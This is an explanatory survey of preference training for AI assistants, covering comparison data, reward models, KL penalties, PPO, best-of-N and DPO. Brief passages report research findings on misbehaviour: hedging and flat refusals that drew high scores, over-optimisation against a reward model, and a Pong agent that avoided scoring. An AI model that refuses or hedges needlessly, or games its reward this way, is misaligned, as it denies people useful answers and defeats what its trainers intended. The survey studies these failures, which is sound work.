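# Training AI assistants by comparing good and bad responses: methods, evidence and guarantees

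## How side-by-side comparisons are collected and what one comparison says

Preference training is a stage in making an AI assistant. Developers take a language model, collect several responses to the same prompt, have a person or another model mark which response is better, and then adjust the language model to write more like the better ones and less like the worse ones. They use it for qualities that people readily recognise but nobody has managed to write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or a story is good. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trace the practice from the first instruction-following assistants of 2022 to the openly released Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, and add that developers still need it wherever no program can check an answer.

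### Demonstrations and their limits

The starting point is a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response. Researchers therefore call the model a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability, written π(y | x), to each possible response y to a prompt x. But predicting web text is different from helping someone. Given a question, a pretrained model may well continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common online.

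Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first correction. A labeller writes a demonstration, which is a good response to a prompt, and training makes that response more probable. The loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the demonstration's tokens, so it falls as the model comes closer to reproducing the text word for word. OpenAI used about 40 contractors and some 13,000 training prompts for this stage of building InstructGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. At Meta, Touvron and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that their results improved when they set aside millions of examples from other sources in favour of fewer, better ones. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations.

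The Llama 2 team also checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written, so they shifted effort from writing answers to judging them. They argued that even skilled annotators write unevenly, and a model that imitates them learns from their worst answers as well as their best. Imitation also limits the model to the level of the best writer, whereas a person can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write either. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind the approach and extends it to models that act as labellers.

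A demonstration also gives no information about what to avoid. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of one response lowers the total for the rest, but the loss does not depend on which ones fall. A bad answer that shares the topic, the tone and half the wording of the good one may become more likely too. In *ORPO*, Hong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model (350 million parameters) on only the preferred responses from a public comparison dataset. The log-probability of the dispreferred responses, which the model never saw in training, rose along with that of the preferred ones. One small model is weak evidence for the size of the effect in large ones, but the cause is the loss itself, which has no term for a rejected response.

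### One prompt, four responses

In an invented example, there are four responses to compare for the prompt "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a ten-year-old in at most two sentences."

| Response | Writer | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | a person | "Sunlight is a mix of colours, and air scatters the blue part much more than the red. So wherever you look, some blue light is on its way to your eyes." |
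| B | the model in training | "Air scatters blue light more than red light, which makes the sky blue." |
| C | a larger model | Four accurate sentences on Rayleigh scattering and the fourth power of the wavelength |
| D | the model in training, second try | "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea." |

In the simplest format, a labeller sees two responses to a prompt and picks one. This adds one comparison to the dataset, made up of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. The worker chose one, and the conversation continued from it. Touvron and colleagues had annotators write a prompt and then choose between replies from two variants of the model. The researchers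 used pairs mainly because the format let them cover the widest range of prompts.

A labeller can also rank the whole set. The ranking A, B, C, D gives a verdict on every pair, and K responses make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four gives 6 and ranking nine gives 36. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses at a time, because reading is the slow part and each extra response adds several pairs. The six pairs from a ranking of four are not independent, since four responses can be ranked in only 24 orders, while six separate yes-or-no verdicts have 64 possible combinations. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the model that was learning to score responses overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in many different pairs. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together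 in a single training step.

A rating scale records how strongly a labeller prefers one response, as well as which one they prefer. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through "A better", "tie" and "B better" to "B much better". An eight-point scale has no middle, so the labeller must lean one way. Touvron and colleagues also gave labellers eight options, but in two steps. Labellers first had to choose a response, then rated the strength of their preference on four levels, the lowest being "negligibly better/unsure".

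In practice, researchers usually drop ties before training, whether or not annotators can mark them. The InstructGPT labellers could mark ties freely, but the researchers left the tied pairs out of training. Bai and colleagues recorded strength of preference, discarded the weakest grade and treated everything left as a plain win of equal weight. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, removed the tie option to make annotators choose, then collected three to five opinions per pair and averaged the three closest. The average rounded to zero for 22% of pairs, which they also left out of training. The training data therefore nearly always records only which response won, according to people who do not always agree with each other.

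The main alternative to comparison is rating, where the labeller scores each response alone, typically from 1 to 5. In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators both rated and compared the same responses, and the two kinds of judgement agreed closely overall (a correlation of 0.90). But annotators still showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

A thumbs up or down gives even less information than a side-by-side comparison, because it records only one bit about one response and doesn't show what the user thinks of any alternative. But companies can collect these ratings from people using their products at almost no cost, and Lambert points to a training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, that accepts them without pairs.

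In all these formats, the instructions define what "better" means. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when marking training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so labellers could have chosen opposite responses from the same pair in the two settings. In part of their project, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful reply. Labellers also have preferences that aren't in the instructions, such as a liking for long answers and for agreement.

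### Models as labellers and pairs that need no labeller

People still label some datasets. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, including degree holders for the science questions and software engineers for the code. Wang and colleagues barred them from using language models to help. They criticise model labellers because GPT-4, a popular choice, favours its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it.

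It is also much cheaper to have models both write and rate the responses. For *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented assistant, the developers sampled four responses per prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random pick from the lower-rated ones became the rejected one. The choice among five judge models made little difference, with the trained models averaging between 56.6 and 57.3 on a set of benchmarks. However, this comparison may not reveal a bias that all five judges share.

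Some pairs can be made without anyone judging which response is better. In mathematics, a correct solution can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. For instructions with a checkable condition, a developer prompts the same model twice, once with the condition and once without. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in lowercase only. The reply to the full request is chosen, the reply to the request without the lowercase condition is rejected, and a few lines of code can confirm the difference. The prompt stored with the pair has to include the condition, or the preference would make no sense. Response C above might have been produced this way, from a prompt without the two-sentence limit.

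In a variant of this method, the Tulu 3 developers had GPT-4o rewrite a prompt to relax one of its constraints, then used the reply to the rewritten prompt as the rejected response to the original. Close to 20,000 such pairs clearly improved the model's score on a test of precise instruction-following. The developers also tried synthetic pairs for mathematics and code, but these did not improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average score, so a clean label evidently does not guarantee a useful pair.

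Automatic construction also lets developers decide how much the two responses should differ. The open recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) follows supervised fine-tuning with training on deliberately high-contrast pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Its developers report that reinforcement learning achieves more after the contrastive stage than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

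### Whose responses to compare

Response D is a mistake that the model in training actually makes. Response C is one it might never produce, and a mark against C spends a labeller's time on a fault the model does not have. This is the case for on-policy data, meaning comparisons between responses from the model being trained or a recent version of it. (In reinforcement learning proper the term is stricter and requires the very latest version.)

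A model's responses change during training, so comparisons of its earlier responses can become outdated. Touvron and colleagues found that each improved version of Llama 2 wrote differently from the last, and warned that a model trained to score responses can quickly lose accuracy on text unlike what it has seen. They therefore collected preferences in weekly batches and gathered new ones from the latest model before each round of training. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks. Repeatedly collecting comparisons costs money, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which one batch of data is generated from the current model before training starts and mixed with existing data from other sources.

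Theory supports collecting each batch of comparisons from the latest model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse how many comparisons are needed to bring the error down to ε. If all the comparisons come from the starting model, the number grows in the worst case like 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times the data. If each batch comes from the latest model, the number grows only like the logarithm of 1/ε, so halving the error takes a fixed number of extra comparisons. This is because each round improves the model's coverage, which is roughly how well its sampled responses span those the ideal policy would give, and better coverage makes the next batch more informative. The proof assumes a simplified class of policies, large enough batches and a labeller who follows exactly the preference model described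 below.

In experiments reported earlier in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found that sampling from the current model and making its bad responses less likely have complementary benefits. Sampling provides varied responses to learn from, while making bad responses less likely produces a stronger training signal from each response.

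A model's own responses (on-policy data) are not always the best training data. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on their own responses and, separately, on responses from other models, using the same automatic labeller for both. Llama-3's win rate rose 9.45 points with its own responses and 3.14 with the others. Zephyr, which started from a much lower win rate, gained 5.58 points from its own responses and 12.65 from the others. Phi-2, the smallest model, got slightly worse when trained on its own responses. But after one round of training on other models' responses, Zephyr gained 12.51 points from its own and only 3.00 from more of the others. The most likely explanation, and roughly the one Sun and colleagues offer, is that a weak model first needs a variety of responses it could not have written, and only later benefits from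 training on its own. On-policy data is a good default for a model that is already competent.

### Measuring how far the model has moved

Preference training shifts probability among responses, and developers want to know by how much. They keep a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the reference model π_ref, and measure the distance from it with the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler):

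KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all responses y.

As an example, a reference model might produce only A, B, C and D, each with probability 25%. If training changes nothing, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0. If training raises A to 70% and leaves 10% for each of the others, the divergence is 0.7 × log 2.8 + 0.3 × log 0.4, about 0.45 with natural logarithms. If the trained model always produces A, the divergence is log 4, about 1.39. The divergence increases most when training shifts probability towards responses that the reference model was very unlikely to produce.

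Nobody can list every possible response of a real model, so developers estimate its distance from the reference model by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging the log ratio over them. Most methods then penalise this distance, with a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets training move the policy far from the reference model, which is what "strong optimisation" means in this field. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02.

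### What one mark says

To learn from wins and losses, researchers need an assumption about how they arise. Nearly all use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score r, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and large gaps approach 0% or 100% without reaching them. Suppose A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores −0.5. Then A beats B with probability σ(1), or 73%, B beats C with probability σ(1.5), or 82%, and A beats C with probability σ(2.5), or 92%. The same result follows from multiplying the odds, since about 2.7 to 1 for A over B times about 4.5 to 1 for B over C gives about 12 to 1 for A over C. The scores therefore give a probability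 for A against C even if no labeller has compared them directly. Chess ratings have the same structure, and in the conversion Bai and colleagues use, one point of score equals about 174 Elo points.

A single comparison is therefore weak evidence of which response is better. Under these scores, labellers still prefer B to A about one time in four. If A is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse than B, seeing A win once raises the odds that A is better from even to only 2.7 to 1.

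The mark is also purely relative. Subtracting ten from all three scores leaves every percentage the same, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. A chosen response was preferred to the other one shown, but it may still be bad. If the labeller sees only C and D, C wins, even though a ten-year-old would get little from it. This is common in real data. In 35% of the Llama 2 safety comparisons both responses were unsafe, so annotators were choosing the less bad one. Some interfaces let the labeller report this. Both HelpSteer datasets offered the option "neither response is valid", and for the later one Wang and colleagues removed any pair for which even one annotator chose it.

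A comparison can improve a model even when the chosen response is not worth imitating, because the difference between the two responses can still show what is better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this with pairs from two weak models, one somewhat better than the other. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained on these pairs did about as well as one trained on the original Tulu 3 preference data, whose chosen responses came from far stronger models, and scored 0.4 points higher on average. In one run, the trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by 5.5 points, even though the chosen responses came from a model that was worse at such problems than the model being trained.

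Researchers disagree about how to use a large collection of comparisons. Some think developers should use them to train a reward model, which can score any new response, and then train the policy to score well. Others think the policy can learn directly from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. A third group treats written principles and checkable standards as the final authority, and comparisons as one way of applying them.

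## The case for learning a judge from comparisons and training against it

The argument for reward models begins with tasks that people can judge but cannot specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write that goal as a function of the robot's sensors, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but doesn't make a decent egg. A person can't always demonstrate the task either, because the robot may have many joints and a body very unlike a human's. But almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which went better.

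The other reason is that reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by scoring its attempts, needs far more scores than people can provide. A reward model fitted to a modest number of human comparisons can score responses that no person has seen. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this cut the human input by roughly a factor of a thousand. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model, with the reward model scoring every response.

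Developers can also test a judge before relying on it by checking its predictions on comparisons held back from training. When Bai and colleagues did this, their reward model trained on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, meaning the gap between two responses' scores accurately predicted how often workers would prefer one to the other. Their reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

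### Fitting the judge

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers replace the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions for the next token, with a small layer that outputs a single number. The network reads the prompt x and the response y, and the number at the final token is the score r(x, y).

Training then uses the Bradley–Terry model in reverse. The marks are known and the scores are not, so training looks for scores that make the observed marks as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

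loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

With the earlier scores of 2 for response A and 1 for response B, the judge gives A a 73% chance of winning. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller chose A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller chose B. The size of the correction equals the probability the judge gave to the response that the labeller didn't choose, so choosing B moves the scores about 2.7 times as far as choosing A. Pairs that the judge already predicts correctly and with confidence hardly change it.

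For a ranking of K responses, Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] · Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The division gives every prompt the same weight, whether its labeller ranked four responses or nine. Scoring all 36 pairs from nine responses also takes little compute, because the network needs to process each response only once.

One variant, used by the Llama 2 developers, subtracts a margin from the gap, so that a response marked "significantly better" has to outscore the other by more than one marked "slightly better" does. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, notes that the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing gains. Another variant treats a ranking as a series of choices (the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on) and multiplies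 their probabilities. With two responses, it reduces to the formula above.

### Training the policy against the judge

Once there is a judge, the goal for the policy is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy itself writes. In practice the algorithm subtracts β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] from the score of each response. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a 200-token response loses one point if every token in it has become about 28% more likely than under the reference model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps responses close to the kind that the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean something.

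The policy produces a response by sampling tokens, and the score can't be differentiated back through that sampling to the weights. Policy-gradient methods therefore work by trial and error. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm compares the score with the policy's expected score on that prompt. The update to the weights makes the response's tokens more probable if it scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse. The size of the step is proportional to the difference between the two scores, which researchers call the advantage.

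Suppose the judge scores A, B, C and D at 2, 1, −0.5 and −2, and the policy starts out writing each of them equally often. The average score is 0.125, so training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. The average rises as the policy improves. Once it passes 1, B is below average and training starts to make it less likely, although its score has not changed.

Most early work on language models used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. PPO keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that learns to predict the score. Newer algorithms often drop the value model to save memory. Group relative policy optimisation, for example, samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score in place of the value model's prediction.

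### The policy that the objective describes

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by exp(r/β), and Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, write the objective for one prompt as

−β · Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))].

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) turns it into π* and adds a constant, β log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. The rest of the objective is −β times the KL divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*.

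Here are the results for the four responses, starting from 25% each:

| Response | Score | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 68% | 88% | 99.995% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 12% | 0.005% |
| C | −0.5 | 6% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| D | −2 | 1% | 0.03% | almost 0 |

At β = 1, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of 2.7, which equals the odds that labellers prefer A to B. At β = 0.1, they grow by a factor of about 22,000. Strong optimisation therefore turns a preference that one labeller in four would dispute into a near certainty. A response that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. Adding a constant to every score still changes nothing, because Z(x) cancels it.

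Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real model. Reinforcement learning therefore only moves towards π* by sampling. (Direct preference optimisation starts from the same formula but doesn't use a reward model.) Training may also stop long before the policy reaches π*. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and usually saw divergences below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1 points. They suspected they could have left the penalty out. In their runs, the length of training must have done much more than β to limit how far the policy moved.

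They also found that, for much of training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. Their explanation is that, for a small shift in the policy, the average score changes in proportion to the shift, while the KL divergence changes in proportion to the square of the shift.

### Best-of-N

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to a prompt, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one.

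Picking the best of N samples can change the model's output only to a limited extent. A response can be returned only if it is among the N samples, so its probability can grow by at most a factor of N. The KL divergence from the original policy is therefore at most log N, which is 2.8 for 16 samples. If the model writes an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts, it needs about 700 samples to have an even chance of producing one. The sampling must also be repeated for every question, whereas a trained policy answers in one attempt.

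Best-of-N is still useful for comparing judges, because it involves no training run that could go wrong. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. As N grew, the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked in quality earlier, and at a much lower level, than those selected by the reward models. Bai and colleagues used best-of-N, usually with N = 16, to collect 52,000 more helpfulness comparisons, this time between responses that were better than their starting model normally wrote. Fine-tuning the policy on the selected responses turns best-of-N into rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as the most basic RLHF technique.

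### Robots, games and summaries

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the real reward from the learning system and gave it only human comparisons between pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robotics tasks.

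Results on the games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The system learned substantially on most of them, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, the same learning algorithm did better with human feedback than with the game's own score. Overtaking by chance is rare, and people gave credit for getting closer to the car in front. Every human-feedback result came from a single run, which limits the strength of this evidence.

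The more persuasive result came from a task that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons to do backflips and land upright each time. One of the researchers made the comparisons in less than an hour.

The judge needed new comparisons throughout the policy's training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the judge captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

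Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language. They collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit post summaries from labellers and trained policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. 61% of the time, labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the ones the posters had written. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. The policies wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the gain, but after a correction for length labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

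That policy also wrote good summaries of news articles, which it had never trained on, and came close to a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries. On news, the reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

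The study does not show whether labellers would have achieved as much by spending the same effort writing summaries instead of comparing them. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not afford to collect an equal quantity of high-quality demonstrations to test this. They also found that labellers eventually liked the summaries less as optimisation against the reward model continued, which was the first clear sign of over-optimisation in this line of work.

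### From one task to general assistants

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues collected human rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This result overstates what the reward model contributed, because InstructGPT had also been trained on demonstrations and GPT-3 had not. In a fairer comparison, labellers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations alone.

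The labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers tested whether the judge had merely learned the tastes of particular people by dividing the labellers into five groups, training reward models on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy in predicting preferences fell only from 72.4% for labellers in the training groups to 69.6% for those in the held-out group. A separate set of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. However, both sets of labellers came from the same hiring platforms, and the researchers describe the result as alignment to a specific group of people, not to human values in general.

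Some of the instructions given to labellers caused faults in the policy. Labellers had been asked to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and InstructGPT learned to hedge on simple questions. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately. Training also lowered scores on several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by adding a third term to the objective, which rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

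At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues wanted one assistant to be both helpful and harmless, so they collected separate comparisons for each quality. Their first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one quality did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful. A reward model trained on both could judge both, and larger models did this better.

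The policies were harder to balance. Early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to their instruction to pick the more harmful reply. As a result, the comparisons had many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful answers to harmful requests, and a flat refusal was enough for a high score. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

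The same project gives good evidence for updating the judge. Bai and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in the source of their 44,000 comparisons. One set came entirely from the starting model, while the other was spread across the starting model, best-of-16 samples and recently trained policies. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set. They also preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers warn against reading much into that figure.

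The judge was weakest on honesty. The researchers wrote two replies to a question about American presidential elections, one admitting ignorance and the other fluent but subtly wrong, and the judge scored the wrong one much higher. Workers had made similar mistakes, often choosing responses with broken web links, and the judge could not learn the importance of checking facts from comparisons made without checking them.

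### What has changed since

Models can now make comparisons in place of people. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used human comparisons for helpfulness and a model's labels for harmlessness.

Developers now also use reward models alongside automatic checks. Lambert describes preference training as one of three parts of modern post-training, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combines these parts. Its developers ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, used rejection sampling to build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples, and finished with a round that combined verifiable rewards for reasoning with learned reward models for general preferences. For problems with right answers, developers can also train a judge on whole solutions or individual steps labelled "correct" or "incorrect".

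According to Lambert, many developers have added a stage to their training recipes in 2026: they train separate specialist models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, then have a single model learn from all of them while it writes its own responses. He counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before this merging step.

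A conventional reward model outputs only a number, so a developer cannot easily tell whether a response scored well for its accuracy or its length. Newer generative judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers can prompt a general-purpose model to do this or train one on comparisons.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained such a judge without anyone writing example judgements for it to copy. For each pair of responses, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight judgements, each with a rationale and a verdict. The human mark on the pair showed which verdicts were right. They then matched right judgements with wrong ones and trained the model to favour the right ones. If all eight verdicts agreed, they told the model which response to prefer and had it write a judgement for each side. They worked this way because people may not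 be able to write a better critique than a strong model can, which is the original argument for comparisons applied to the judge.

On comparisons from a commercial chatbot developer, the reasoning judge predicted human choices in creative writing 72.4% of the time, against 69.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same data. Its lead in mathematics and code was less than a percentage point and not statistically significant. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge without this training, reached only 55.6% on creative writing, close to guessing. This supports the case for learning a judge, since a strong general model evidently did not capture these particular labellers' preferences. Ye and colleagues also found that their judge picked up less of a bias they had deliberately planted in the training data.

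A written judgement takes more computation, because the judge generates up to several hundred tokens, while a conventional reward model reads the response once. This judge also compares two responses instead of scoring one, so developers must turn its verdicts into rewards to use it for reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that generative judges still tend to score lower than conventional reward models on the standard tests of judging accuracy.

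## The case for training directly on the contrast between good and bad responses

Supporters of direct training think it is unnecessary to turn comparisons into scores first. In each comparison, one response should become more likely and the other less likely, and the policy already assigns both a probability. Training can adjust those probabilities directly, without fitting a scoring model or sampling and scoring new responses.

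*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that training directly on the contrast between good and bad responses doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy for convenience. Its method, DPO, aims for the same optimal policy as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but uses an ordinary classification loss.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a given set of scores:

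π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This gives the policy if the scores are known. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the scores if the policy is known:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

The first term measures how much more likely the optimal policy makes a response than the reference model did. The second contains Z(x), which nobody can compute. But Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap between two scores, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses:

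P(A beats B) = σ(β · log[π*(A | x)/π_ref(A | x)] − β · log[π*(B | x)/π_ref(B | x)]).

The last step is to replace π* with the policy in training, π, and look for the weights that make the labellers' marks as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen | x)/π_ref(chosen | x)] − β · log[π(rejected | x)/π_ref(rejected | x)]).

This is the reward model's loss with β · log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward, and they subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

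The four answers about the blue sky provide a check. At β = 1, the optimal policy raised A from 25% to 68% and left B at about 25%. The implicit reward is therefore log(68/25), or 1, for A and 0 for B. A gap of 1 means labellers prefer A 73% of the time, the same rate as with the original scores of 2 and 1.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, this substitution doesn't restrict which preferences the method can represent. For any set of scores that fits the Bradley–Terry model, some policy has implicit rewards that predict the same preferences. The two methods can still produce different policies when comparisons are limited and training is imperfect.

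### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · w · [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)],

where w = σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen).

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. Each step therefore pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down, with the same weight w on both. (The loss depends only on the gap, so the chosen response can still become less likely overall, as long as the rejected one falls further.)

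The policy here acts as the judge, and as in reward-model training, the weight w is the probability it gives to the wrong verdict. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and w is 0.5 for every pair. Once the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, w is below 0.05. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. A likely reason is that a log-probability has no lower limit, so training with an unweighted loss keeps lowering the probability of responses that are already very unlikely.

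Small changes in the probability of each token can produce the 22,000-fold change in odds that corresponds to a lead of 1 at β = 0.1, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both responses have 200 tokens, it is enough for each token of the chosen one to become about 2.5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 2.5% less likely.

The response pairs are fixed before training starts, so the policy doesn't have to generate text as it trains. Developers can also compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them, and keep only the policy in memory, whereas PPO needs four networks. Lambert thinks DPO's biggest effect has been to let many more people experiment with preference training.

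### The first comparisons with reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they knew the true reward. A small model, GPT-2-large, continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier determined which of two continuations was more positive. Across 22 training runs with several methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward for any given KL divergence from the reference model. It also did better than PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores. Because that version of PPO used the true reward, its weakness must have been in the optimisation.

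They then trained on the Reddit summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone barely improved the starting model. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time.

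On Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO matched or beat picking the best of 128 samples with a reward model, and used far less computation per answer. But the researchers had no good PPO policy to compare it with on this task. They tried a public one, but found no prompt or sampling setting that made it better than the base version of Pythia 2.8B, the model they had started from for DPO. Their models had at most about 6 billion parameters, and when GPT-4 judged summaries, it preferred longer ones than people did unless its prompt also asked about concision. These results established DPO as a serious method, but did not show that it was better than PPO at large scale.

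### Variants of the loss

Developers can train on whole rankings by making the same substitution in the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation uses single responses that users approved or disapproved of, and raises or lowers each response's implicit reward relative to a baseline.

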